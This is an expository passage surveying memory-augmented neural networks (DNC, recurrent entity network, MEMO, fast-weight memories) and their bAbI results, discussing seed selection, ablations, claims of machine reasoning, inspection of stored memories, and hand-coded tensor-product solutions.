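A table of *temporal links*, *L*, records the order in which the network wrote to its memory slots. The entry *L*[*i*, *j*] is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot *i* directly after slot *j*. Multiplying a set of read weights by *L* moves the attention to the slots written next, and multiplying by the transpose of *L* moves it to the slots written just before. Each read is a learned mixture of a step forward, a step backward and a content lookup.

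On the football story, a trained DNC could store "Mary has the football" in one slot and "Mary is in the office" in another. When the word "football" arrives in the question, content lookup finds the first slot. The controller receives that slot's contents along with the question mark, and the next lookup can search for Mary. If Mary has moved twice, two slots match, and the links show which one the network wrote later. All this is harder to learn than in the memory network because the DNC gets a stream of single words and punctuation marks rather than a story already divided into sentences.

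Every read and write in the DNC involves every slot, at least slightly, which makes large memories slow. In the sparse version by Rae and colleagues, each read uses only the few best-matching slots, typically four or eight. Each write goes either to the slots just read or to the least recently used slot, and the link table keeps about eight links per slot. With roughly 2,000 slots, this version ran about 440 times faster than the original.

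### The recurrent entity network

The recurrent entity network of Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, does most of its work while it reads the story, before it has the question. It has a fixed number of slots, 20 in the bAbI experiments. Each has a key *w*ⱼ, which stays the same after training, and a content *h*ⱼ, which changes with the story. When a sentence arrives as a vector *s*, every slot updates itself at the same time and by the same rule:

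- gate: *g*ⱼ = σ(*s* · *h*ⱼ + *s* · *w*ⱼ)
- proposed content: *h̃*ⱼ = φ(*Uh*ⱼ + *Vw*ⱼ + *Ws*)
- update: *h*ⱼ ← *h*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ*h̃*ⱼ, followed by rescaling *h*ⱼ to length 1

Here φ is a simple activation function. The rescaling makes the network forget, because keeping the vector at a fixed length shrinks the old content when new content is added.

Henaff and colleagues illustrate the design with the sentences "Mary picked up the ball" and "Mary went to the garden", assuming that one slot has come to represent Mary and another the ball. The first sentence matches both keys, so both slots record that Mary has the ball. The second sentence does not mention the ball, but the ball's slot now contains Mary, so the sentence matches the slot's content and opens its gate. A match score of 3 sets the gate to 0.95. A slot for John should stay shut, which requires a clearly negative score, because a score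 of 0 leaves the gate half open.

After this, the question needs only one lookup. The network weights the slots by softmax(*q* · *h*ⱼ), where *q* is the question vector, and the ball's slot already contains the garden. The slots do not exchange information, but if Mary is already in the garden when she picks up the ball, her own slot then holds both the garden and the ball, so a search for the ball can find the answer there.

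### Separate words, keys and pairs

Later designs changed what a slot contains. *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020) keeps the memory network's repeated lookups but stores the word vectors of a sentence side by side instead of adding them up. It learns how to combine them, so it needs no fixed formula for word order. It also makes several lookups in parallel at each hop, and a small recurrent network determines when to stop, based partly on whether the attention is still changing between hops.

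The neural Turing machine and similar networks use the same vector both to find a memory and to supply its content. Dou and Principe (2023), in *Universal Recurrent Event Memories for Streaming Data*, argue that this limits precision, because a search then mostly returns memories that resemble the search key. Their network stores a separate key and value for every word and weights each value by exp(−‖*q* − *k*‖²/2σ), where *q* is the query, *k* the stored key and σ the width of the match. Unlike softmax weights, these do not have to sum to one, so a query that resembles no key returns almost nothing. The controller has only linear layers, and Dou and Principe report state-of-the-art results on bAbI with far fewer parameters than other memory networks.

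*Fast-weight* memories store pairs without slots. To record that the value *v* belongs to the key *k*, the network adds their outer product *vk*ᵀ to a matrix *M*. The outer product is a table of every entry of *v* times every entry of *k*. Suppose Mary's key is (1, 0) and John's is (0, 1), and the network pairs Mary with the office, (3, 1), and John with the garden, (0, 2). *M* then has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), and multiplying it by Mary's key gives back (3, 1). If the two keys overlapped, with a dot product of 0.3, the result would be the office plus 0.3 times the garden. These memories are called fast-weight because *M* works like a layer of network weights but changes with every input, while ordinary weights stay fixed after training. *Self-attentive associative memory*, or STM, uses outer products to relate stored items to one another and keeps these relations in a second memory, separate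 from the items.

### The published scores

The table gives average error rates over the twenty tasks, with the number of tasks passed in parentheses. That number can be fractional when it is averaged over runs.

| Network | Training questions per task | Training | Best run | Average over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Rae and colleagues) | 10k | Joint | 28.0% (3) | 28.7% (2.9) |
| Memory network (Sukhbaatar and colleagues) | 1k | One per task | 13.9% (9) | Not given |
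| Memory network (Sukhbaatar and colleagues) | 10k | Joint | 7.5% (14) | Not given |
| Memory network, larger (Sukhbaatar and colleagues) | 10k | One per task | 4.2% (17) | Not given |
| DNC (Graves and colleagues) | 10k | Joint | 3.8% (18) | 16.7% (8.8) |
| DNC (Rae and colleagues) | 10k | Joint | 5.2% (16) | 12.8% (11.8) |
| Sparse DNC (Rae and colleagues) | 10k | Joint | 2.9% (19) | 6.4% (15.9) |
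| Entity network (Henaff and colleagues) | 1k | One per task | 29.6% (5) | Not given |
| Entity network (Henaff and colleagues) | 10k | One per task | 0.5% (20) | Not given |
| Entity network (Henaff and colleagues) | 10k | Joint | 7.4% (16) | 9.7% (15) |
| MEMO (Banino and colleagues) | 10k | Joint | 0.21% (20) | 0.86%, five best settings only |

When both are trained jointly on all the tasks, the best DNC has a clear lead over the memory network, with 3.8% error against 7.5%. Graves and colleagues report the 7.5%, along with six failed tasks. An often-repeated but misleading comparison puts the memory network's error at 4.2%, which makes the two designs look almost equal. Banino and colleagues list the 4.2% as if it came from joint training, but Henaff and colleagues present it as the result of training a separate network for each task.

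According to the MEMO paper's appendix, training batches came from the test dataset, which would make the model's score of 0.21% meaningless if true. This is probably a writing error, because the main text describes training on the joint 10k training set.

### Averaged models and chosen seeds

In the early version of their paper, Sukhbaatar and colleagues dealt with bad random seeds by training ten networks and averaging their output probabilities. If three of the ten fail to learn a task, the other seven can outweigh them. They report that this improved the average score by a few percent and, more importantly, made the results much less variable. Their main figures, 11.3% error with the 1k training set and 6.4% with the 10k set, came from this averaging. The LSTM and the other baselines in the comparison did not use it.

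Choosing the best of several runs can have an even larger effect, especially when researchers choose separately for each task. Suppose a network learns any one task in 30% of its runs. With one run per task, it would pass about 6 of the 20 tasks. With ten runs per task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%, so it would pass about 19. Joint training leaves less room for selection, because a single run has to do well on all the tasks.

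The entity network's 0.5% error comes from a selection of this kind. Henaff and colleagues ran ten networks for each task, because results on some tasks varied so much, and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also let the network keep 130 sentences for task 3, but only 70 for the other tasks. When they trained a single network on all twenty tasks, the error averaged 9.7% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

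Unlucky seeds explain only a small part of the gap between 0.5% and 9.7%, since even the best of the five jointly trained networks had 7.4% error. Most of the gap appears with joint training, mainly on two tasks. The best joint network got 52% of the induction questions and 63% of the path-finding questions wrong, which accounts for 5.8 of its 7.4 points of error. The separate networks got only 0.2% and 2.3% of these questions wrong. Henaff and colleagues give only the selected runs for the separate networks, so a typical one's score is unknown.

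The seed matters much more for the DNC. The best of 20 networks passed 18 tasks, while the average network passed about 9 and had more than four times the error. On task 1, the best network answered every question correctly, while the average network got 9% wrong. On path finding, the error averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 37 points, and the best network's error was 4%. Part of the difference may also come from the settings. Graves and colleagues searched for the settings with the best average and for those that produced the best single network, and these were different for the DNC.

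MEMO appears more stable, though its average error of 0.86% still covers only the five settings with the lowest validation loss. Even among these five, accuracy on task 3 averaged 94.2%, just below the pass mark.

A best run shows that a design can represent a solution and that training can find it at least once. The averages are a better measure of a method's reliability, and they also improve with an added memory. In the experiments of Rae and colleagues, average error fell from 28.7% with the LSTM to 12.8% with the DNC and 6.4% with its sparse version. Suitable external memories therefore help networks learn more of the tasks, given 10,000 questions for each, but the averages do not show that a typical run solves all twenty.

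### What remains with 1,000 training questions

None of the networks in the table met the original target of learning every task from 1,000 questions with weak supervision. Henaff and colleagues call the 1k setting an open problem, and the DNC and MEMO results all come from the 10k setting.

Of the two designs tested with both 10k and 1k training questions, the entity network did better with 10k and the memory network did better with 1k. With 10k questions and one network per task, the entity network had 0.5% error and the memory network 4.2%. With 1k, the entity network had 29.6% and the memory network 13.9%. A likely reason is that the memory network keeps every sentence, so it doesn't have to learn what to store, while the entity network has to learn how to update its slots before they hold anything useful.

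The memory network keeps a large part of its lead over the plain LSTM at 1k, as these error rates on selected tasks show:

| Task | LSTM, 1k | Memory network, 1k | Entity network, 1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Single supporting fact | 50% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 2 Two supporting facts | 80% | 8.3% | 56.4% |
| 3 Three supporting facts | 80% | 40.3% | 69.7% |
| 14 Time | 73% | 1.7% | 62.9% |
| 15 Basic deduction | 79% | 0% | 57.8% |
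| 16 Basic induction | 77% | 1.3% | 53.2% |
| 17 Positional reasoning | 49% | 51.0% | 46.4% |
| 19 Path finding | 92% | 82.8% | 90.4% |

The largest gains are on tasks where the network has to find one or two relevant sentences among others. The memory network still scores near chance on positional reasoning and not much better on path finding. Any success on these two tasks depended on more training data and changes to the design. Even with 10k training questions, the larger memory network got 18.6% of the positional questions wrong.

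Labels for the supporting facts helped when networks were trained on 1,000 examples per task. The best strongly supervised memory network had 6.7% error, while ten weakly supervised ones averaged 11.3%.

### How much the memory contributes

Researchers can test whether the memory is responsible for a gain by removing or changing one part of a network and training it again. These *ablations* show that much of the improvement came from sources other than the memory.

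Sentence encoding is one such source. The entity network normally multiplies each word's vector by learned factors for its position before adding the vectors up. Removing these factors discarded word order and raised error with the 10k training set from 0.5% to 10.9%. The network then failed six tasks, even though its memory was unchanged. Most of the failures were on tasks such as two-argument relations and path finding, where swapping two words changes a sentence's meaning. With the same simplified encoding, the memory network had 15.6% error, so the entity network's design also improves the score.

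The training procedure also affects scores. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained without the softmax in each hop at first, then restored it once the validation score stopped improving. With 1k training questions, this reduced the error on induction from 52.2% to 1.4%, with no change to the memory. Nearly all the jointly trained networks in the main table, including the best DNC, still got about half of the induction questions wrong with 10k training questions. They probably failed this task more because of how they were trained than because of limits on what they could store.

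In MEMO, too, a large gain depends on a part that stores nothing, *layer normalization*, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard average and spread. With separate words and repeated attention, the best run had 5.0% error, and adding layer normalization reduced it to 0.21%. With neither repeated attention nor normalization, error was 10.4%, so how the network searches its memory also matters. But these are single best runs, and it is unclear how much of each difference would remain in an average.

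Two other comparisons, both using averages, tie gains to the memory more directly. Rae and colleagues tested a network that reads and writes like the sparse DNC but has no temporal links. Over 15 runs it averaged 11.5% error, compared with 6.4% with the links. The links reduced error most where sentence order matters, from 30.9% to 7.1% on task 2, from 31.4% to 9.4% on task 3, and from 15.0% to 5.6% on time reasoning. On path finding, where sentence order is irrelevant, the error hardly changed (33.7% without the links and 30.8% with them).

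The other comparison concerns networks that bypass their external memory. A DNC's answer depends both on what it reads from that memory and on the output of its LSTM controller, which has a memory of its own. In *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018), Taguchi and Tsuruoka hypothesize that training often ends in a partial solution that uses only the controller. On a simple copying task, they found neural Turing machines that produced partly correct output without reading from the slots where the machines had stored the input. They changed the network, without changing the number of parameters, so that the controller's own memory still guides reading and writing but no longer feeds directly into the answer. Information from earlier in the story therefore has to pass through the external memory.

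The networks were trained jointly on six bAbI tasks with 10k questions each, and the results were averaged over ten runs. A plain LSTM had 24.5% error, an ordinary DNC 15.0% and the modified DNC 3.2%. On time reasoning, the ordinary DNC had 58.6% error, slightly worse than the LSTM's 55.7%, while the modified DNC had 15.4%. This is good evidence that the external memory can handle these tasks and that an ordinary DNC often fails to learn to use it. The modification did not help every network. The error of a neural Turing machine with a simple ungated controller rose slightly, from 25.4% to 27.5%.

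The type of memory also has to suit the task. Henaff and colleagues tested this outside bAbI with a task in which two agents turn and move on a grid of 100 squares and the network has to predict their final positions. With 20 steps, the memory network got 63% of the answers wrong, the plain LSTM 16% and the entity network none, each in the best of five runs. The memory network stored every move and could make 18 hops, but it had to reconstruct the whole route after the question arrived. The LSTM and the entity network could update the agents' positions with each step.

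## Claims of reasoning, and what inspection of the trained networks shows

A bAbI score measures how many questions a network answers correctly. The networks' developers and the companies that employed them also made claims about how the networks reach those answers. Some claimed only that the networks can answer a certain kind of question, while others claimed that the networks understand language much as people do.

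### What researchers and reporters claimed

Some claims went no further than the test results. Facebook described memory networks in *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2015) as a system that "can read and then answer questions about short texts". Graves and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the DNC can answer "synthetic questions designed to emulate reasoning and inference problems in natural language". This wording leaves open whether the network reasons, since a question can emulate a reasoning problem and still have an easier solution.

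Other statements did attribute reasoning to the networks. Weston and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *Memory Networks* that such networks "reason with inference components". Graves and colleagues concluded from their bAbI and graph experiments together that DNCs are "able to process and reason about graph-structured data". In *Differentiable neural computers*, an article on DeepMind's website, Wayne and Graves (2016) wrote of machines that "store knowledge quickly and reason about it flexibly". They presented the DNC as an early step toward neural networks that can "think slowly". They also explained that they used phrases such as "make choices" about a program because it learns from scratch how to use its memory.

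Henaff and colleagues made the more specific claim that the entity network is "able to accurately track the world state while reading text stories", and credited its bAbI results to this ability. This implies that the network keeps a running record of the story, whatever the question is. A network could instead chain facts only after it gets the question, without tracking the world state.

The strongest claims were about understanding language. According to Facebook's *Teaching machines to see and understand* (2015), memory networks let the company's systems "understand language more like a human would". The announcement called the added memory "short-term", while the researchers' own abstract calls it long-term. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, had demonstrated a memory network on a short summary of *The Lord of the Rings* at a conference in March 2015. Business Insider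 reported that the system can "understand and remember a story", and that Schroepfer took its answers about Frodo and the ring as a sign that it understands how the people, objects and times in the story are related. McNulty (2015), in *Facebook Diving Deeper into AI With Text & Video Recognition*, quoted a more modest claim by Facebook at the same conference, that the technology "enables a machine to perform relatively sophisticated question answering".

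In their papers and talks, the researchers were usually more careful than this. Graves and colleagues described their problems as "relatively small-scale synthetic tasks", and Henaff and colleagues called their network a promising step toward tracking complex worlds. Weston warned in a lecture, *Memory Networks for Language Understanding*, that toy tasks "do not give all the answers", and wrote on one of the closing slides that sophisticated reasoning on bAbI "doesn't always happen as clearly on real data". The introduction to a RE•WORK interview with Antoine Bordes, another bAbI researcher, described deep language understanding by machines as still "highly challenging".

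The press was sometimes less enthusiastic than the researchers. The Register's *AI is all trendy and fun* (2016) covered the entity network under a headline calling it a long way from "true intelligence". It called the bAbI task simple because the statements are four or five words long and all have the same structure, with the character's name first.

### What understanding a story involves

Whether the networks understand stories depends on what a reader should know after reading one. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that most designers of reading tests never define this and look for difficult questions instead. For stories, they propose a "template of understanding" with four groups of questions, based on psychological research into what readers pay attention to. They regard it as a minimum, since it omits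 such things as a story's message.

| Group | What a reader should know | Where bAbI touches it | What bAbI leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where people and things are over time, and where events happen | Most tasks, including 1–3, 17 and 19 | How people and things are physically oriented |
| Temporal | What happens in what order, and how long each state lasts | Tasks 3 and 14 | Questions about how long a state lasts |
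| Causal | How events and states bring about other events and states | Tasks 2 and 3, where carrying an object moves it | Questions about why an object is where it is |
| Motivational | How beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions | Task 20 | Beliefs, and why a desire leads to a particular action |

Dunietz and colleagues criticize most of the bAbI tasks for starting from a form of reasoning, such as chaining facts, instead of from what a reader needs to know. In their view, it doesn't matter how many inference steps, if any, a reader needs to reach a fact, as long as the reader reaches it. They consider the tasks on time, positions, sizes, path finding and motivations the closest thing to their proposal in any existing dataset, though the stories are unrealistically simple.

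Their example shows how much a "why" question can involve. A dog called Rover runs out of the door, feels the rain, barks and runs back inside. To explain why Rover went in rather than staying outside, a reader has to know that Rover was outside, that running to a place gets you there, that rain falls on things outside but not inside, and that most dogs would rather stay dry. In task 20, the answer to "Why did John go to the kitchen?" is the single word "hungry". A network can learn from the training stories that hungry people go to kitchens without learning that kitchens have food or that eating ends hunger.

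Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, start from a psychological model of reading with three levels. The *surface structure* is the words and grammar of the text. The *textbase* is the set of statements in the text, with local links between them, such as which person "she" refers to. The *situation model* is a coherent picture of the whole situation, often linked to images, sounds and background knowledge. It covers time, space, causes, intentions and objects, and a reader revises it as new information arrives.

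They illustrate the levels with a story about a princess who climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep and reaches a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" needs only the surface structure. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" should need the textbase, although a reader might get it right just by looking for a place name. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" needs a situation model, because the reader has to imagine events that are not in the story.

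By this scheme, most bAbI tasks test the textbase. Sugawara and colleagues put coreference, spatial and temporal relations, and logical reasoning at that level. They also include chaining several facts, because it does not necessarily require a coherent picture of the whole text. If the entity network tracks where everyone is, it has a small part of a situation model, which covers space and objects but not causes or intentions.

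Sugawara and colleagues also cite a definition by Christopher Burges that does not use levels. A machine comprehends a passage if it can give an acceptable answer to any question about it that most native speakers would answer correctly. This standard is demanding even for a bAbI story, because a person who can say where Daniel is can also say who is in the hallway with him, while a network trained on task 2 has never had to answer questions about who is with him.

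### Attention on the supporting facts

The memory network is easy to inspect because its attention weights show how much it reads from each sentence. Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed these weights for a few stories next to labels marking the supporting facts. These labels were not used in training. In a story from the induction task, Brian and Greg are frogs, Lily is gray, Brian is yellow and Julius is green. The question is "What color is Greg?", and the supporting facts are the two sentences about frogs and the one about Brian's color.

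| Hop | Sentence with the most weight | Its weight | Weight on other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greg is a frog. | 76% | 6% or 7% on each sentence about a color |
| 2 | Brian is a frog. | 98% | 2% on the sentence about Greg |
| 3 | Brian is yellow. | 100% | None |

The network correctly answers "yellow". Its attention moves from Greg to another frog and then to that frog's color, the same steps a person might list when explaining the answer.

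A story from task 2 shows a similar pattern. John drops the milk, takes it again and moves to the hallway, while Sandra goes to the bathroom and Mary to the bedroom. When asked where the milk is, the network gives the sentence in which John takes the milk 88% of its weight in the first hop and all of it in the second. In the third hop it gives all its weight to John's move to the hallway, rather than to Mary's move, which is the latest in the story.

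Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that the network "successfully learns to focus on the correct supporting sentences", but they present the stories as illustrations and do not count how often this happens over a whole test set. The four stories in the main text all end in a correct answer. The size reasoning story is less tidy than the others, with only 21% of the first-hop weight falling on the five sentences shown.

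They provide more systematic evidence by varying the number of hops. These are error rates for networks trained jointly on all the tasks with 10k questions each:

| Task | Supporting facts | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Two supporting facts | 2 | 62.0% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 15 Basic deduction | 2 | 42.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 Basic induction | 3 | 47.3% | 46.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 Three supporting facts | 3 | 80.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |

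If the network looks up one fact per hop, it should need two hops for a question with two supporting facts and three for a question with three. The first three rows fit this prediction very well. Task 3 does not, because the third hop barely reduces the error. The network may combine two facts in one hop, since a single hop can read from several sentences at once, or it may answer some of these questions without using all three facts. The results support the claim that the network chains facts in the simpler tasks, but it is less clear what each hop contributes in task 3.

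### The entity network's record of who is where

The entity network does not store sentences, so it has no attention over the story to inspect. Henaff and colleagues instead looked at what its slots contained after it had read a story from task 2. In the story, Mary picks up the milk, goes to the hallway and then the garden, and discards the milk there. John picks up the football in the bedroom, puts it down in the hallway and goes to the kitchen. Sandra goes from the kitchen to the hallway, and Daniel also goes to the hallway.

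To interpret a slot, the researchers compared its content with each vocabulary word's row in the matrix that turns the network's internal vectors into answers. They listed the closest words. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Slot | Closest word | Similarity | Situation at the end of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Hallway | 0.135 | In the hallway |
| Milk | Garden | 0.111 | In the garden |
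| John | Kitchen | 0.501 | In the kitchen |
| Mary | Garden | 0.442 | In the garden |
| Sandra | Hallway | 0.394 | In the hallway |
| Daniel | Hallway | 0.689 | In the hallway |
| Bedroom | Hallway | 0.367 | Nobody there |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 0.483 | John is there |
| Garden | Garden | 0.281 | Mary and the milk are there |
| Hallway | Hallway | 0.475 | Sandra, Daniel and the football are there |

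All six slots for people and objects have the right place as their closest word. The story names four places, so random guesses would get all six right about once in 4,096 attempts. The football is the most impressive case because its slot has to follow John from the bedroom to the hallway and then stop following him when he puts the ball down. Sandra's slot still has a trace of her previous location, with the kitchen as its second-closest word at 0.121. The matches are much weaker for the two objects than for the people, perhaps because the network has to infer an object's location from the movements of whoever carries it.

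The slots for places contain nothing useful. None of them is closest to the name of a person or object in that place, and the empty bedroom's slot is closest to "hallway". Henaff and colleagues suggest that this is because task 2 has no questions like "who is in the kitchen?" They claim that the network stores more than it needs for a specific question, and the table supports this in that the network recorded where Daniel was although the question was about the milk. But it seems to have recorded only the sort of fact that the training questions ask for.

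The researchers' method would probably have missed the names of people in these slots. The answer to a question in task 2 is always a place, so training pushes the rows for "John" and "Mary" away from every vector the network produces, and the word closest to a slot's content will usually be a place, whatever the slot contains. Three of the four place slots are closest to their own names, which may be left over from the start of the story, when the network sets each slot's content equal to its key. The table is therefore good evidence of what the network recorded about people and objects, but weak evidence of what it failed to record about places.

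The table also describes a different network from the one that passed all twenty tasks. To make the slots readable, Henaff and colleagues assigned each one to a particular word, and they used the simpler sentence encoding that ignores word order. According to their appendix, networks of this kind got 3.0% of the questions in task 2 wrong and failed eight of the twenty tasks. The best-scoring network learned its keys during training. The Register combined facts about the two networks when it wrote that the researchers had not assigned the entities in advance for bAbI and that the network had stored them correctly in its slots. The table does not show whether the best-scoring network's slots correspond to people and objects at all.

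Henaff and colleagues also found evidence of state tracking without inspecting the network's internals. On their grid task, an entity network trained on stories of up to 20 steps made no errors on stories of 40 steps and had an 8% error rate at 80 steps. A network that had memorized typical stories would be unlikely to do this well on stories twice as long as any it had seen.

### Whether the answer depends on the record

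A readable record can exist inside a network without the network using it for its answer. How likely this is depends on the design.

In the memory network, the link between attention and answer is quite direct, because each stored vector comes from the words of a single sentence and its position in the story. In the example with the milk, every other sentence that names a place has a weight of 0.00 in every hop, so "hallway" almost certainly came from the sentence about John. The weights do not show why the network attended to that sentence. To find out, researchers could change one word so that Mary takes the milk instead of John. The correct answer would then be "bedroom", and if the network follows whoever has the milk, its third hop should shift to the sentence about Mary.

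The entity network's answer must also depend on its slots, since they are its only source of information about the story, but it is less clear which slot it uses. When the question is about the milk, three slots in the table would give the answer "garden": the milk's, Mary's and the garden's own. The network might have looked up the milk, as the researchers intended, or read one of the others. Henaff and colleagues do not report the weights of this final lookup.

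Researchers could test whether the answer depends on the milk's slot by running the network on a second version of the story, in which Mary takes the milk to the kitchen instead of the garden, and copying only that slot into the original run. If the answer changes to "kitchen", it depends on the slot, whereas an answer that remains "garden" must come from somewhere else. As a check, copying in Daniel's slot from a story in which Daniel is elsewhere should leave the answer unchanged. Repeating the test over hundreds of stories would show how often the milk's slot controls the answer, which a table for one story cannot show.

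The DNC is harder to interpret because its controller can bypass the external memory. Taguchi and Tsuruoka's modified DNC prevents this bypass, but that intervention changes the network's design instead of a single run.

Graves and colleagues inspected the DNC's memory on problems other than bAbI. They trained a separate decoder to read the memory slots while the network followed routes on a map of the London Underground, and recovered the connections it had stored. In a puzzle with movable blocks, they could predict the network's first move from its memory many steps before it made the move. Over 800 episodes, these predictions were right 89% of the time, compared with 17% for guesses based on how common each move is. These figures are more informative than a single example, but a decoder that researchers train can pick up information the network never uses. For bAbI, the claim that the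 DNC reasons depends only on its scores.

Sugawara and colleagues point out that interpreting a model does not explain what a dataset measures, so even a complete account of a network's workings would leave that question open. An experiment might prove that the answer depends on the milk's slot, but it would not show that the task requires any knowledge of milk.

### The argument from scrambled words

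Weston and colleagues released the tasks in English, in Hindi, and in English with scrambled words that people can't read. They wanted to imitate a learner who meets a language for the first time, and wrote that a good learning algorithm "should perform similarly on all three".

Average scores over many seeds must be the same for the scrambled and original versions, because the network never uses the spelling of a word, only the column of numbers assigned to it, which starts out random. The scrambling replaces each word consistently, so that "kitchen", for example, always becomes "nektich". If "nektich" gets the column that "kitchen" had, and likewise for every other word, the two training runs are identical. If the words get different columns, the effect is the same as choosing a different random seed.

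Swapping the words "kitchen" and "football" throughout the data would produce sentences such as "Mary grabbed the kitchen" and "Mary went to the football". A person would find these absurd, but the network would learn the task just as well as before.

If a network scores the same when the words lose their ordinary meanings, its score cannot show that it knows those meanings, for example that people cook in kitchens or that milk is a liquid. The same applies to the task on motivations, where the network only has to learn that one arbitrary symbol tends to go with another. This argument applies to networks that learn all their words from the bAbI stories. A system that already knew English from other texts might do better on the readable version, and Weston and colleagues expected methods with such outside resources to perform differently on the three forms.

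The argument does not rule out every kind of understanding. Someone who reads "The dax is in the wug. Mary carried the dax to the fep" can say where the dax is without knowing what "dax", "wug" or "fep" means. That reader has still understood how the things in the text are related. According to Graves and colleagues, many bAbI stories amount to a graph in which, for example, a link labeled "contains" connects the playground to John. Scrambling the words changes the graph's labels but not its connections. To answer questions about the graph, a network must have learned something about what each verb does, such as that an object someone "grabbed" moves with that person until it is "dropped". These patterns are arguably part of what the verbs mean, and a reader who did not know them could not follow the story.

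Weston and colleagues gave a version of this reply when they wrote that the mechanisms for learning the tasks are part of the key to understanding text. Their position is compatible with both accounts of comprehension above, which count spatial and temporal relations among the things a reader must grasp. It supports the claim that a network can understand how the things in a bAbI story are related, if the network has learned what the verbs do and has not found an easier way to get the answers. It offers little support for Facebook's statement that memory networks let machines understand language more like a human, because people connect the word "kitchen" with actual kitchens and these networks do not.

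## Rules written by hand that solve the tasks

A programmer who solves the bAbI tasks with hand-written rules has to write down all the knowledge the program uses, so the length of the solution gives some idea of how much knowledge the tasks require. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) wrote a solution using an ordinary grammar parser and a few vector operations. It answered every test question correctly on eighteen tasks, and scored 99.8% on three-argument relations (task 5) and 99.5% on basic induction (task 16).

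Lee and colleagues wrote their program by hand partly because a trained network's wrong answers are hard to explain. The network may have misread a sentence, stored the facts badly or lacked the capacity for the task, and people cannot read its intermediate results to find out which. They cite a 2015 blog post on this point by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, "Deconstructing AI-complete question-answering: going beyond toy tasks". This difficulty weakens the original claim that failure on a task gives unequivocal feedback about a system's abilities. In the hand-written program, parsing, storage and reasoning are separate steps, so the researchers could check each one. The parser made no mistakes, because the vocabulary is tiny and the grammar unambiguous.

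### The football as a product of vectors

The program gives every person, object and place a vector of length one. It treats "Mary got the football" and "Mary travelled to the garden" as statements of the same kind, in which something belongs to a container. The football belongs to Mary, and Mary belongs to the garden. The program stores each statement as the outer product of the two vectors, the operation that fast-weight memories also use. With *f* for the football, *m* for Mary and *g* for the garden, the sentences become *fm*ᵀ and *mg*ᵀ. Multiplying them gives

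(*fm*ᵀ)(*mg*ᵀ) = *f*(*m*ᵀ*m*)*g*ᵀ = *fg*ᵀ

The term *m*ᵀ*m* is the squared length of Mary's vector, which is 1, so her vector disappears from the product. The result, *fg*ᵀ, is exactly how the program would store the statement that the football is in the garden.

For a small example, let *f* = (1, 0), *m* = (0.6, 0.8) and *g* = (0, 1).

| Statement | Product | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
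| The football belongs to Mary | *fm*ᵀ | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Mary belongs to the garden | *mg*ᵀ | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.8 |
| The football belongs to the garden | *fg*ᵀ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The 1 in the last line is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8. Multiplying the football's vector (1, 0) by this matrix gives (0, 1), the garden. If Sandra, with vector (0.8, −0.6), had gone to the garden instead, the same entry would be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and we could conclude nothing about where the football is. Only two people can have vectors at right angles to each other when each vector has two numbers, but longer vectors allow many names to have directions that barely overlap.

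When the question "Where is the football?" arrives, the program does the following:

1. It multiplies *f*ᵀ by every stored statement. The statement about Mary getting the football yields *m*ᵀ, and statements about other things yield vectors close to zero.
2. It takes the most recent result whose length is close to one.
3. If that result is a person, it repeats the search with the person's vector.
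4. If the result is a place, it gives that place as the answer.

When Mary drops the football, the program finds her current location and stores *fg*ᵀ, so the football stays in the garden after she leaves. The two searches correspond closely to two hops of a memory network, except that the network has to learn the matching rule, which Lee and colleagues fixed in advance.

### One rule for most of the tasks

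The location tasks require three pieces of common sense. Nobody is in two places at once, a carried object goes wherever its carrier goes, and a dropped object stays put until someone takes it. Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, wrote the main steps as two rules of logic, where at(*x*, *y*, *t*) means that *x* is at or with *y* at time *t*:

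- transitivity: if at(*x*, *y*, *t*) and at(*y*, *z*, *t*), then at(*x*, *z*, *t*)
- persistence: if at(*x*, *y*, *t*) and *t*′ comes directly after *t*, then at(*x*, *y*, *t*′)

They then derived vector operations that carry out both rules. For example, persistence carries forward a vector for "the apple is with John", and when John drops the apple, they subtract that vector.

Transitivity, or a close variant of it, also solves tasks that have nothing to do with location:

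| Task | Two statements with a shared term | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Two supporting facts | The football is with Mary. Mary is in the garden. | The football is in the garden. |
| 15 Basic deduction | Jessica is a mouse. Mice are afraid of cats. | Jessica is afraid of cats. |
| 16 Basic induction | Lily is a lion. Lily is green. | Lions are green. |
| 18 Size reasoning | The chocolate fits in the chest. The chest fits in the box. | The chocolate fits in the box. |
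| 20 Agents' motivations | Sumit is bored. Sumit went to the garden. | Bored people go to the garden. |

For induction and motivations, the program reverses the first pair so that the shared name is in the middle. Lily then drops out of the multiplication, as Mary did, which leaves a link between lions and green.

Many of the remaining tasks change only the form of the statements or the answers. For a yes/no question, the program finds the person's location and compares it with the place in the question. It handles "Sandra is no longer in the garden" by moving Sandra to a place called *nowhere*. For "Bill is either in the school or the office", it stores both places in one slot and answers "maybe" when the question names one of them. Task 3 requires the program to store each new location together with the previous one, so that it can reconstruct the apple's route and name the stop before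 the hallway. In task 5, the program does the same with successive owners.

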